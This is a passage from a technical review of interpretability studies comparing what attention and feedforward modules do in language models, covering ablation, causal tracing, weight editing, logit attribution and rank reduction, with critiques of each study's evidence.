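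### Scoring damaged models with an aphasia test

Roll and colleagues damaged both attention and feedforward modules, and used a text-only aphasia test to describe how language models fail. Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, and clinicians distinguish its forms by their symptoms. The researchers did not claim that the models have the condition.

They studied five models of about 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They set 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the weights to zero in one matrix of one block at a time. The matrix was one of the four in the attention module (query, key, value and output) or one of the three in the gated feedforward module (gate, up and down). Each damaged model answered prompts such as "Tell me about the best trip you ever took", "Do you cut grass with an axe?" and "Please repeat exactly: catastrophe". Google's Gemini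 2.5 Flash checked the 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms.

The outputs could fail in very different ways. One Gemma model repeated "The boy is pushing the girl" after losing a key matrix in the middle of the network. It wrote little except "the" when a gate matrix was missing from the first block, and vague text such as "She has a thing. The boy has a thing." when an up matrix was damaged.

On average, however, attention and feedforward damage had similar effects. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 percent of outputs after feedforward damage and 56.8 percent after attention damage. Roll and colleagues also treated the rates of the 21 symptoms as a vector and measured the distance between the averages for attention and feedforward damage. The distance was 3.73 percentage points, or 8.05 when they removed the whole matrix. The smaller distance is about the same size as the effect of moving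 from one level of damage to the next.

They conclude that feedforward damage leads to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, whereas attention damage disproportionately affects fluency and word forms. That would be a double dissociation, but their detailed results don't support it. The table lists the eight symptoms whose frequency differed most between the two kinds of damage, and all eight were more common after feedforward damage.

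| Symptom | Extra rate after feedforward damage (points) |
|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 2.72 |
| Off-topic text | 1.36 |
| Fixed or automatic phrases | 1.05 |
| False starts | 0.98 |
| Repetition loops | 0.86 |
| Short, simplified utterances | 0.79 |
| Unclear target | 0.71 |
| Invented words | 0.52 |

Only the differences for unclear meaning and false starts were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. False starts are a fluency symptom, so this result goes against the claim that attention damage is worse for fluency.

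When differences all run in one direction, general damage is an obvious explanation, and the feedforward matrices are also larger. Across the first 13 blocks of the Gemma model, the gate matrices have 103.5 million weights and the key matrices only 3.8 million. Roll and colleagues therefore compared feedforward and attention damage that produced similar numbers of symptoms, and the distance between the averages was still 4.60 points. In two models, they also matched individual cases by how much the damage changed the next-token probabilities. The median distance between matched cases was 28.3 points, but this is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two attention matrices matched in the same way would also produce somewhat different symptoms.

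These controls make it unlikely that the amount of damage explains the whole difference. But the difference is too small and inconsistent to assign particular symptoms to either module. A classifier that used a model's symptoms to predict which kind of module was damaged had a balanced accuracy of 55 percent on models it had not seen, where guessing would give 50 percent. The pattern of symptoms also depends on which model scores the outputs. On a sample of outputs, a second scoring model found a difference of about the same size between damage to key matrices and feedforward damage. However, the cosine similarity between the two scorers' patterns of differences was −0.38, so they tended to disagree about which symptoms each kind of damage made more common.

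Intact models also showed many of the symptoms. On open-ended prompts, repetition, fixed phrases and off-topic text appeared at an average rate of 33.4 percent in damaged models and 32.3 percent in intact ones. The test was least sensitive to late damage, and damage past about 70 percent of the network's depth had almost no effect on symptoms. This fits Menta and colleagues' finding that late attention matters little for general ability, but the aphasia test doesn't measure the recitation of training text.

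### A few activations that the whole model needs

Removing a very small part of a model can also cause general damage. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would ruin a model. They use "neuron" for any single activation in the model, including those in attention, not just the hidden numbers in a feedforward module. They ranked the neurons by how much each activation changed when they added random noise to the embeddings of a short text. They then set the highest-ranked activations to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

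In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. Most were in the down projection, the matrix that writes the feedforward module's output to the residual stream, and they were concentrated in the first and last blocks. Three neurons were enough in Qwen2.5-72B, where perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10 to about 22,000. The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72-billion-parameter model, but its table shows one that large only for Gemma-7B.

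The critical neurons depended strongly on one another. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking any three of the four raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but masking all four raised it to 1.6 million.

Qin and colleagues ran control masks on three small models, using the same ranking to choose neurons in attention and in the up and gate projections. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Critical neurons masked | 1,000 up and gate neurons masked | 1,000 attention neurons masked |
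|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.2 | 1,730,000 (3 neurons) | 43.1 | 109.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.9 | 1,590,000 (4 neurons) | 307.4 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 | 387,000 (4 neurons) | 497.6 | 14.8 |

The extreme vulnerability is therefore specific to certain activations in the down projection, at least in these small models. Masking 1,000 attention neurons harmed Qwen2.5-0.5B more than masking 1,000 neurons in the up and gate projections did, so the controls don't show that attention matters less in general. The published results for the control that masked random gate neurons appear to repeat those for the top-ranked up and gate neurons, so that control adds no independent evidence.

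In three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, masking the critical neurons reduced the scores on all seven benchmarks to zero, including tests of factual knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. The results therefore show no dissociation between these abilities. Guessing would have earned a score above zero on the multiple-choice tests, so the masked models must have stopped giving usable answers. In a set of examples, Llama-3.3-70B answered every question with a string of backslashes. Such a result can't show whether the model has lost any particular fact.

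The damage may not come only from losing what the feedforward modules themselves compute. Qin and colleagues leave open whether the critical neurons are connected to attention sinks, which are positions, often the first token, that receive a large share of attention from many heads. If these neurons help create the sinks, masking the neurons would disrupt attention throughout the later blocks.

The scaling experiment also suggests that the neurons provide something other than information about the text. Setting them to zero raised Llama-3.3-70B's perplexity from 5.5 to 3.9 million, but reversing their signs raised it only to 25.8. If the neurons carried specific content, reversing their signs should do at least as much harm as removing them. The model seems to depend on these activations being large, whatever their sign. Replacing them with their average over many texts would help show whether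 they mainly act as constants.

### Removing each module during logical reasoning

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of removing attention modules, feedforward modules and both on the same task. Each prompt stated some facts and asked for the value of a logical expression, as in "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each only on problems it solved both in their original form and after a change that reversed the answer.

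In each block, the experiment replaced the attention output, the feedforward output or both at the positions of the facts, the expression or the query. Each output was replaced with its average over all positions in the same prompt. The experiment measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

All three kinds of removal gave the same rough order in all four models. Removal at the facts mattered mostly in early blocks, at the expression in middle blocks and at the query in late blocks. The order stayed the same when the expression and query came before the facts. Compared with feedforward removal, attention removal had more of its effect in the middle and late blocks, where the model combines the expression and the query with earlier information. Joint removal showed the early importance of the facts more clearly.

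Attention and feedforward modules both contribute at each stage, and their timing differs only in degree. This is evidence against a simple division in which one kind of module reads the facts and the other applies the logical rule. The experiment can't separate two behaviours, because every removal affects the same one, answering the logic problem correctly.

General damage explains part of the pattern. In a few early blocks, removal had a large effect at all three parts of the prompt, so Chen and colleagues rely on the relative order of the effects rather than their peaks. General damage can't explain why the most important part of the prompt changes with depth, but the architecture partly can. The model's answer comes from its output at the last position, and no attention module follows the last block, so changing that block's output at the positions of the facts can't affect the answer.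 In any decoder transformer, the effect of removing either kind of module at those positions must therefore disappear by the last block.

The choice of replacement also limits what the comparison can show. A module's average output over the prompt still contains some information about the prompt's facts and operators, so the removal is incomplete. How incomplete it is may differ between attention and feedforward modules, depending on how much each module's output varies between positions.

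Chen and colleagues found more specific effects when they replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with their averages over many prompts. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the outputs of 64 heads that attend to the truth values in the facts lowered the probability difference by 0.74, while replacing those of 64 heads outside the groups they had identified raised it by 0.04. In Mistral-7B, even the heads outside those groups were important, so the experiment revealed little specialisation. The researchers did not divide the feedforward modules into comparable groups, and they acknowledge that their results show when these modules matter but not what they compute.

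## Patching and decomposing the activations behind an answer

Removing a module can show that an answer depends on it, but not what the module contributes. To find out, researchers split the final vector into contributions from each module, or copy activations from one run of the model into another. Much of the evidence that feedforward modules store facts comes from such experiments. This section again uses the example "The Colosseum is in", which an intact model continues with "Rome".

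### Adding up the contributions to "Rome"

The residual stream at the last position is the sum of the embedding of "in" and every module's output there. In an invented model with two blocks, the stream has only two numbers. The first raises the logit of "Rome" and the second raises the logit of "Paris".

| Source | Output | Effect on "Rome" | Effect on "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
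| Embedding of "in" | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Attention, block 1 | (1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Feedforward, block 1 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Attention, block 2 | (4, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Feedforward, block 2 | (1, −2) | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The effects are a fifth of the outputs because of the final normalization, which divides the whole vector by its root-mean-square size $\rho$ before the unembedding. Here $\rho = \sqrt{(7^2 + 1^2)/2} = 5$. If $C$ is a module's output and $u_t$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, then

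$$\text{direct effect of } C \text{ on } t = \frac{C \cdot u_t}{\rho}$$

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, and some subtract the vector's mean, but both steps are linear, so the result is still a sum of separate contributions.

Which module looks most important depends on the comparison. The second attention module raises "Rome" the most, but the feedforward module after it does just as much to put "Rome" ahead of "Paris", mainly by lowering "Paris".

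The sum holds only if $\rho$ stays fixed, but every module helps to determine $\rho$. If we delete the second attention module's output and leave the others as they are, the vector becomes (3, 0), $\rho$ falls to 2.12 and the logit of "Rome" rises slightly to 1.41, even though the deleted output had a direct effect of 0.8. When the vector has thousands of coordinates, one module usually changes $\rho$ much less.

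A module's total effect also includes its effect on later modules. If the last feedforward module returned (−1, 0) when the attention output was missing, the final vector would be (1, 2). The logits would be 0.63 for "Rome" and 1.26 for "Paris", so the model would wrongly answer "Paris". The lead of "Rome" would fall by 1.83, about three times the attention module's direct effect of 0.6. Self-repair can do the opposite and make the total effect smaller than the direct one.

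### Direct contributions to medical answers

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared direct contributions with ablation in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a general one and one trained further on medical text. The models had to choose the definition of a medical term from five options and, in a second task, decide whether a term in a clinical note was jargon. Keng and Sun scored each attention head and feedforward module by how often its direct contribution alone would have selected the right option.

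On the definitions task, both versions had the same top four components, which were three attention heads and one feedforward module. Ablating the top 20 components by setting their outputs to zero reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while ablating random components reduced it more slowly, so direct effects did identify components that mattered for the task. On the jargon task, ablating the top components reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random ones, but the models started at only 58.8 and 53.1 percent, where guessing gives 50, so they had little accuracy to lose.

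Keng and Sun also multiplied each direct contribution by a learned weight $w_j$:

$$\text{logits} = \sum_j w_j\, \frac{C_j W_U}{\rho}$$

This reweighting changes how much each component counts in the final sum without changing the input to any other component. It raised the medical model's accuracy on the jargon task from 53.1 to 56.1 percent and lowered the general model's from 58.8 to 57.8. In the medical model, the learned weights nearly eliminated one head and one feedforward module that favoured the answer "jargon". Both were among the best components for choosing definitions, so a component that helps with one task can push the model towards wrong answers on another.

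The ranking doesn't give a good estimate of how much attention and feedforward modules contribute overall, because it compares single heads with whole feedforward modules. The answers were also letters, so a head that copies the letter of the chosen option to the last position would score highly even if other components had worked out the definition.

More fundamentally, the method cannot detect what feedforward modules contribute at earlier positions in the Colosseum prompt. A module that processes the word "Colosseum" adds its output to the stream at that position, but the logits come from the stream at "in". The module's direct effect on "Rome" is therefore exactly zero, even if its output supplied the Colosseum's location. Detecting that contribution requires intervening at the earlier position.

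### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that compares three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "Colosseum". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer.
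3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but the researcher puts one clean activation back. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

Suppose the probability of "Rome" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after restoring some feedforward outputs at the last token of "Colosseum". The corruption has a total effect of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The restored outputs have an indirect effect of 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, so they recover half of the probability lost to the noise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the ratio of indirect to total effect as a percentage, which makes facts with different starting probabilities easier to compare. The paper also explains that researchers restore a module's outputs over several neighbouring blocks at once because a single module contributes too little for its restoration to have much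 effect.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around the fifteenth block, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feedforward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more than feedforward modules at the last token of the prompt.

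A restored stream could still affect the answer through either kind of module in later blocks. To separate these effects, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the subject's last token while holding all the feedforward outputs there at their corrupted values. They call this severing the feedforward modules. For example, restoring the stream in an early block might normally raise the probability of "Rome" to 0.40, but only to 0.12 with the feedforward modules severed. Nearly all of the benefit would then depend on later feedforward modules responding to the restored stream.

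In GPT-2 XL, severing the feedforward modules removed the effect of restoring the residual stream in the lowest blocks, but hardly changed the effect of restoring it in higher blocks. The feedforward modules had presumably already added what the answer required by the higher blocks. Severing attention at the same token produced no comparable change.

Meng and colleagues inferred that feedforward modules in the middle blocks take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. The severing result is good evidence that feedforward processing of the subject is necessary, but the facts need not all be stored in those modules' weights. For example, the modules might add a general description of the Colosseum, which a later attention module converts into "Rome".

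### Attention knockout and three steps of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested what happens between the subject and the answer. They studied about 1,200 correctly answered prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They blocked chosen connections between positions instead of adding noise.

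Attention knockout sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity in every head of a block. This makes the attention weight zero, so no information can pass directly between those positions in that block. If a head at "in" gives weights of 0.5 to the subject "Colosseum", 0.3 to "is" and 0.2 to "in" itself, blocking "Colosseum" changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Preventing the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Preventing it from attending to the remaining words lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drops in earlier layers. From these and other tests, they derived a three-step account of recall.

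In the first step, early feedforward modules enrich the subject's representation. For the Colosseum, the stream might come to encode related words such as "Rome", "Italy" and "gladiator". To measure this, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the stream at the subject's last token and took the top 50 tokens. The share that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words, rose with depth to almost 50 percent. Setting the feedforward outputs of ten consecutive early blocks to zero cut this share by about 88 percent on average, while doing the same to attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent.

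Next, information about the relation reaches the last position. In the Colosseum prompt, "is in" indicates that the answer should be a place.

Finally, attention extracts the answer from the enriched subject. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention module's output at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token in 68.2 percent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for feedforward modules. The answer's average rank in the subject's representation was about 1,000 before an attention module moved it to first place, so attention did more than copy.

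In 30.2 percent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the value and output matrices of some attention head already linked a token of the subject to the answer. This result resembles the attention-only solution in Nichani and colleagues' theory, where those matrices convert a subject into possible answers. The result is evidence that attention stores some facts as well as retrieving them.

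In the enrichment measurements, a high share of related words doesn't prove that the model can recall a particular fact, and applying the unembedding to an early stream only approximates what later modules can read from it. As in Ovcharov's masking experiment, information can also take an indirect route, here from "Colosseum" to "is" and then to "in". Cutting the direct connection in several blocks at once reduces this leakage but doesn't rule it out. The 60 percent loss still shows that the direct connection matters.

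### Whether tracing predicts where editing works

Meng and colleagues took their traces as support for the idea that specific feedforward modules store facts, and they tested it by editing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats a feedforward module's output matrix as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces. The new value $v$ is an output that makes the model give a different answer, such as "Paris" for the Colosseum. In the simplest case, with $k$ of length 1 and column vectors, the edited matrix is

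$$\hat{W} = W + (v - Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $k$ gives $v$, and any key perpendicular to $k$ produces the same output as before. The full method adjusts the update for correlations between keys so that it changes other memories as little as possible.

In one test on GPT-2 XL, ROME changed the model's answer for 99.8 percent of the facts. That rate alone is poor evidence about where the model stores facts, because ordinary training of one layer on the new fact succeeded 99.6 percent of the time. Meng and colleagues relied more on ROME's ability to extend the change to paraphrases without altering unrelated facts.

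Hase and colleagues argued in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that a successful edit at the traced location doesn't show that stronger traces lead to better edits, that the edit has to be made there, or that it works best there. They found that edits could succeed in blocks other than those where tracing had located the fact, and that tracing gave no useful guidance on which feedforward module to edit.

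This finding removes the main reason for treating a successful edit as proof of where a model stores a fact. Causal tracing could still be right about normal recall. If the model usually adds "Rome" in block 15, an edit in block 5 could still put "Paris" into the stream and change what every later module receives. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle feedforward module could store any fact, in which case edits should work in several of them. The comparison was mostly between feedforward modules at different depths, so it is weaker evidence about whether facts are stored in feedforward modules or attention.

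A related problem appears when researchers train only the components that seem responsible for a task. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) varied the number of components selected this way for arithmetic. Training worked best with about 3,000 to 3,500 components, almost 80 percent of the total. With so much of the model selected, the gain is weak evidence that the researchers had found the right components.

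### Different traces in Qwen models

The early traces came from GPT models, and newer model families don't all give the same result. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feedforward outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs there also had a large effect. They conclude that Qwen models keep much of their factual knowledge in early attention modules.

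Their severing experiment seems to contradict this. They severed the modules with the largest restoration effects and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | Feedforward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues argue that severing connections fails to suppress attention because information can take other routes. They therefore set the outputs of five consecutive modules to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention modules substantially reduced this count in the Qwen models.

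A simpler explanation fits all three results. Many names consist of several tokens, and early attention has to combine them at the last one. Restoring attention's output would restore the complete name, and removing it would leave the feedforward modules with only part of the name. Severing attention after the name is complete would have little effect, while severing the feedforward modules would still prevent recall. If so, attention is necessary in Qwen models but does not have to contain the facts. Choe and colleagues list differences in how models split subjects into tokens as a possible cause.

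The results also do not divide neatly by model family. Early attention had a clear effect in GPT-2 Large, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on it in the removal test, and one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) found an even stronger dependence on early attention. Ablating every attention head in the first block lowered accuracy on simple facts by 97.2 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia models, the results depended on which facts were tested. Ablating the heads of one middle block destroyed all of the 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the full set of facts it knew. On the easier facts that all three Pythia models knew, no single block in the two larger models accounted for more than 30 percent of the accuracy. To destroy 80 percent of it, Venkatesh had to ablate 93 heads in the 6.9-billion-parameter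 model, 50 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 135 of the 144 heads in the smallest. The paper reports this number inconsistently for the smallest Qwen model, giving one head in its table and eight in its text.

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, because disabling one shared set of keys and values affects several heads. But Qwen and Pythia also differ in training data, and the study used question-and-answer prompts for Qwen and plain sentences for Pythia. LLaMA-3.1-8B also has grouped-query attention, yet in Choe and colleagues' experiments it behaved like the GPT models.

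The result also doesn't show that the first attention module stores facts. In both larger Qwen models, the most important head for a task about tracking names in a sentence was also in the first block. This suggests a general bottleneck, similar to the one Kim and colleagues found in the first attention module of CodeLlama-34B. Venkatesh ablated only attention, so the experiment doesn't compare attention with feedforward modules.

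### Feedforward updates for recall but not for copying

These traces all involve facts that are not in the prompt. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether feedforward modules play the same role when the answer is in the prompt.

In one experiment, researchers applied the unembedding to GPT-2 Medium's residual stream after every block as the model named the capital of Poland. At the last position, the top token first became "Poland", and then a feedforward module about three quarters of the way through the model added a vector that changed it to "Warsaw". The researchers inserted this vector into prompts that repeated a few random words and the name of another country but did not suggest capitals. When the country was China, the vector promoted "Beijing".

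Across countries, the vector raised the right capital from about tenth to third place on average and put it first in 21.3 percent of cases. Similar vectors put the capitalized form of a word first in 53.5 percent of cases and the past tense of a verb first in 7.8 percent. The same vector worked with different inputs, so it seems to represent the relation "capital of" more than any one fact. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for relations with one answer per input.

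Ablating a set of middle and late feedforward modules did comparatively little harm when the prompt already contained the answer, but the same modules were crucial when the model had to recall it. Merullo and colleagues took this as support for the common claim that feedforward modules recall facts while attention copies from context. Their study was an important early test of that claim, but the ablation shows only a single dissociation, and copying may simply be less sensitive to damage than recall.

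Merullo and colleagues' account also differs from Geva and colleagues' three-step account on which module produces the answer. In Merullo and colleagues' example, the country's name reaches the last position and a feedforward module turns it into the capital. In the three-step account, attention usually extracts the answer from the subject. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Merullo and colleagues gave the model a solved example that established the task. GPT-2 models seem able to use either route, so neither study justifies a general rule about which kind of module supplies the answer.

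### Attention that acts through feedforward modules

Suppose a prompt states that the Colosseum is in Madrid and then asks where it is. The prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. If the model answers "Madrid", attention may have copied the word directly from the prompt or stopped feedforward modules from recalling "Rome".

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, separated these possibilities in models that accept both text and images. They measured the model's preference as

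$$M = \log P(\text{remembered answer}) - \log P(\text{answer in context})$$

so a positive number favours "Rome" and a negative one favours "Madrid". They then blocked attention from the tokens naming the entity to the misleading context, starting in the first block and continuing to a chosen depth. In another run, they applied the same block but replaced the feedforward outputs at the entity's tokens with those from the ordinary, unblocked run.

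Suppose $M$ is −3 in the ordinary run, 1 with attention blocked, and −2.5 with attention blocked but the ordinary feedforward outputs restored. Blocking attention has a total effect of 1 − (−3) = 4. With the feedforward outputs restored, the effect is only −2.5 − (−3) = 0.5, so the other 3.5 passes through them. The 0.5 is direct only in that it bypasses these feedforward modules, since it can still pass through other positions and later attention modules.

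Paraselli and colleagues used both runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-8B. When the prompt named the entity in text, blocking attention shifted the models strongly towards the remembered answer, and restoring the ordinary feedforward outputs removed most of the shift. They conclude that attention to the conflicting statement suppresses recall by the feedforward modules.

Another possible explanation is that restoring the ordinary feedforward outputs puts the context's answer back into the stream, since they come from a run in which attention had already read "Madrid". A separate ablation makes this less likely. If those outputs carried "Madrid", removing them should push the model towards "Rome", but doing so had little effect when the entity was in text.

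When the entity was shown in a picture instead of named in text, blocking attention changed the models' preference only slightly, and ablating early or middle feedforward modules shifted it towards the context. The researchers' explanation is that a model needs more blocks to recognize a picture, so feedforward modules recall the fact before attention can detect the conflict. Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country for 83.0 percent of buildings shown in pictures and 2.2 percent of those named in text.

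Gemma-3-27B had almost no such gap, with 2.9 percent for pictures and 3.6 percent for text. Blocking attention moved the model towards the remembered answer in both cases, and ablating feedforward modules had much less effect than in the smaller models. This fits successful suppression in both cases. But no reported run on this model held feedforward outputs at their ordinary values, so the conclusion that the effect passes through them is inferred from the other models.

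These experiments show that the common claim is too simple. Attention handles the conflicting context, but much of its effect on the answer comes from changing what feedforward modules recall, so the whole effect can't be credited to one kind of module.

### Decomposing weights across module boundaries

All these methods assume that a module, or at least a head, is a sensible unit of analysis. But a module may perform many unrelated operations, and a single operation may be spread over several heads or use both attention and feedforward modules. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) tested a way of dividing the weights that doesn't assume each head has its own function.

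They trained a four-block model with 67 million parameters and applied one method to its 16 attention matrices and eight feedforward matrices. The method writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each part responds to one direction in its input, $V_c$, and writes in one direction, $U_c$. A small remainder, $\Delta$, makes the sum exact. A separate network estimates how important each part is at each position, with a score $g$ between 0 and 1. Training keeps these scores as low as possible while preserving the model's predictions when unimportant parts are partly or completely removed. The removal step multiplies each part by a number between $g$ and 1, chosen either at random or by an optimizer that searches for the most damaging combination.

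The result had about 10,000 active parts, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each position. Most attention parts had weights in several heads. For example, one query part and one key part together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads of the second block. Ablating heads one at a time would split this operation among the heads.

Other operations used both attention and feedforward modules. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. A feedforward part in the first block responded to "princess" and added information associated with women. Attention in the last block then carried that information to "lost", where it made "her" more likely. Ablating one part of that attention module's output matrix changed the top prediction to "his". Separately, feedforward parts responded to the verb "lost" and made a pronoun more likely.

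The path from "princess" resembles the three-step account of factual recall, in that feedforward modules first enrich the representation of an earlier word and attention then acts on it. Each type of module does an identifiable part of the operation, but neither does all of it. The distinction between attention and feedforward modules therefore remains useful even when the weights are divided more finely.

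Whether such a description seems complete depends on how severely researchers test it. Six parts were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895 when the researchers scaled every part by its importance for this prediction. When an optimizer chose the most damaging way to switch the other parts back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts kept it at 0.443 in the same kind of test. The six parts leave out much of what suppresses competing answers.

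The decomposition of the whole model has similar weaknesses. Its prediction loss was 2.84 nats with random removals, compared with 2.71 for the original model, but a long search found combinations of removals that broke its predictions. Braun and colleagues have not yet shown that the method works on models large enough to hold the range of facts studied in GPT-J or Qwen2.5-7B.

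## Truncating feedforward weights, and which module learns what first

Researchers can remove part of a weight matrix instead of a whole module. Doing this in late feedforward modules sometimes improves a model's answers. One explanation is that feedforward modules learn simple word associations early in training, and that these associations later compete with information that attention draws from the prompt.

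### Splitting a matrix into ranked components

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER) in *The Truth is in There*. LASER replaces one weight matrix in a trained model with a lower-rank approximation, without further training.

The approximation comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of components:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

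The vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the vectors $v_i$. When the matrix multiplies an input column vector $x$, component $i$ measures how much of the direction $v_i$ the input contains, scales that amount by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result in the direction $u_i$. LASER keeps only the $r$ components with the largest singular values. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other matrix of rank $r$ has a smaller worst-case error on inputs of length 1.

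A component with a small singular value can still determine the answer. Suppose a matrix has two components, one with a singular value of 3 that raises the score of "Spain" and one with a singular value of 1 that raises the score of "the". If the input contains 0.2 of the first direction and 1 of the second, "Spain" scores 0.6 and "the" scores 1. Dropping the smaller component reduces the score of "the" to 0, so the answer changes from "the" to "Spain".

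LASER has three settings: the type of matrix, the block it is in, and the fraction $\rho$ of the rank to keep. Sharma and colleagues chose the best combination on 20 percent of each dataset and measured accuracy on the remaining 80 percent.

### What LASER improves

Sharma and colleagues cut the input matrix of GPT-J's last feedforward module to 1 percent of its rank, and the model's accuracy on CounterFact, a collection of short factual prompts, rose from 13.1 to 24.0 percent. Truncating early feedforward matrices made the model worse. Heavily truncating attention matrices did little damage, but the gains were usually smaller than for feedforward matrices. This comparison used only GPT-J and CounterFact, and most of the later experiments tried truncating only feedforward matrices.

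Truncation helped most with facts that were rare in the training data. On questions that only the truncated model answered correctly, the intact model mostly gave common words such as "the" or "of". With only the small components, the model gave either such words or a wrong answer of the right type. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these components hold conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word.

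The scoring may account for part of the gain. GPT-J generated only one token per question, so an output of "the" counted as wrong even if the right answer would have come a few words later. Truncation may have just led the model to state sooner an answer it could already give. Truncation also raised perplexity on general text from 4.8 to 5.0, so the removed components had some use. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero improved accuracy by a similar amount, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on singular value decomposition.

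The best setting varied a lot between tasks. For GPT-J, it was in the last block for CounterFact, the fifteenth for identifying a person's gender from a biography, and the eighth for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) repeated the search with nine levels of truncation, which gives 28 × 2 × 9 = 504 combinations for GPT-J, and found that 100 examples were often enough to choose among them. They think this is because truncation mainly adapts the model to a dataset's prompt format, which is much the same in every example.

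One of their results shows that the accuracy gains can be misleading. On a test with two possible answers, "entailment" and "non-entailment", intact GPT-J scored 37.1 percent. The original search raised this to only 38.3 percent, but one of the faster searches found a truncation that scored 62.9 percent. The scores 37.1 and 62.9 add up to 100, as they would if the intact model always gave one answer and the truncated model always gave the other, with no improvement in reasoning.

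### A recall task with built-in noise

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, built a small task to study where generic answers come from. Its vocabulary has 65 characters and one generic noise token, with letter frequencies taken from Shakespeare. One character is the trigger in every sequence, and each sequence has its own randomly chosen correct token. Whenever the trigger appears, the next token is the correct one with probability $1-\alpha$ and the noise token with probability $\alpha$.

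Suppose the trigger is "q", the correct token is "m" and the noise token is "#". A sequence might contain "q m", later "q #" and then "q m" again, before ending in "q". The model has to look back through the sequence to predict "m", but it can predict "#" just from the last token being "q".

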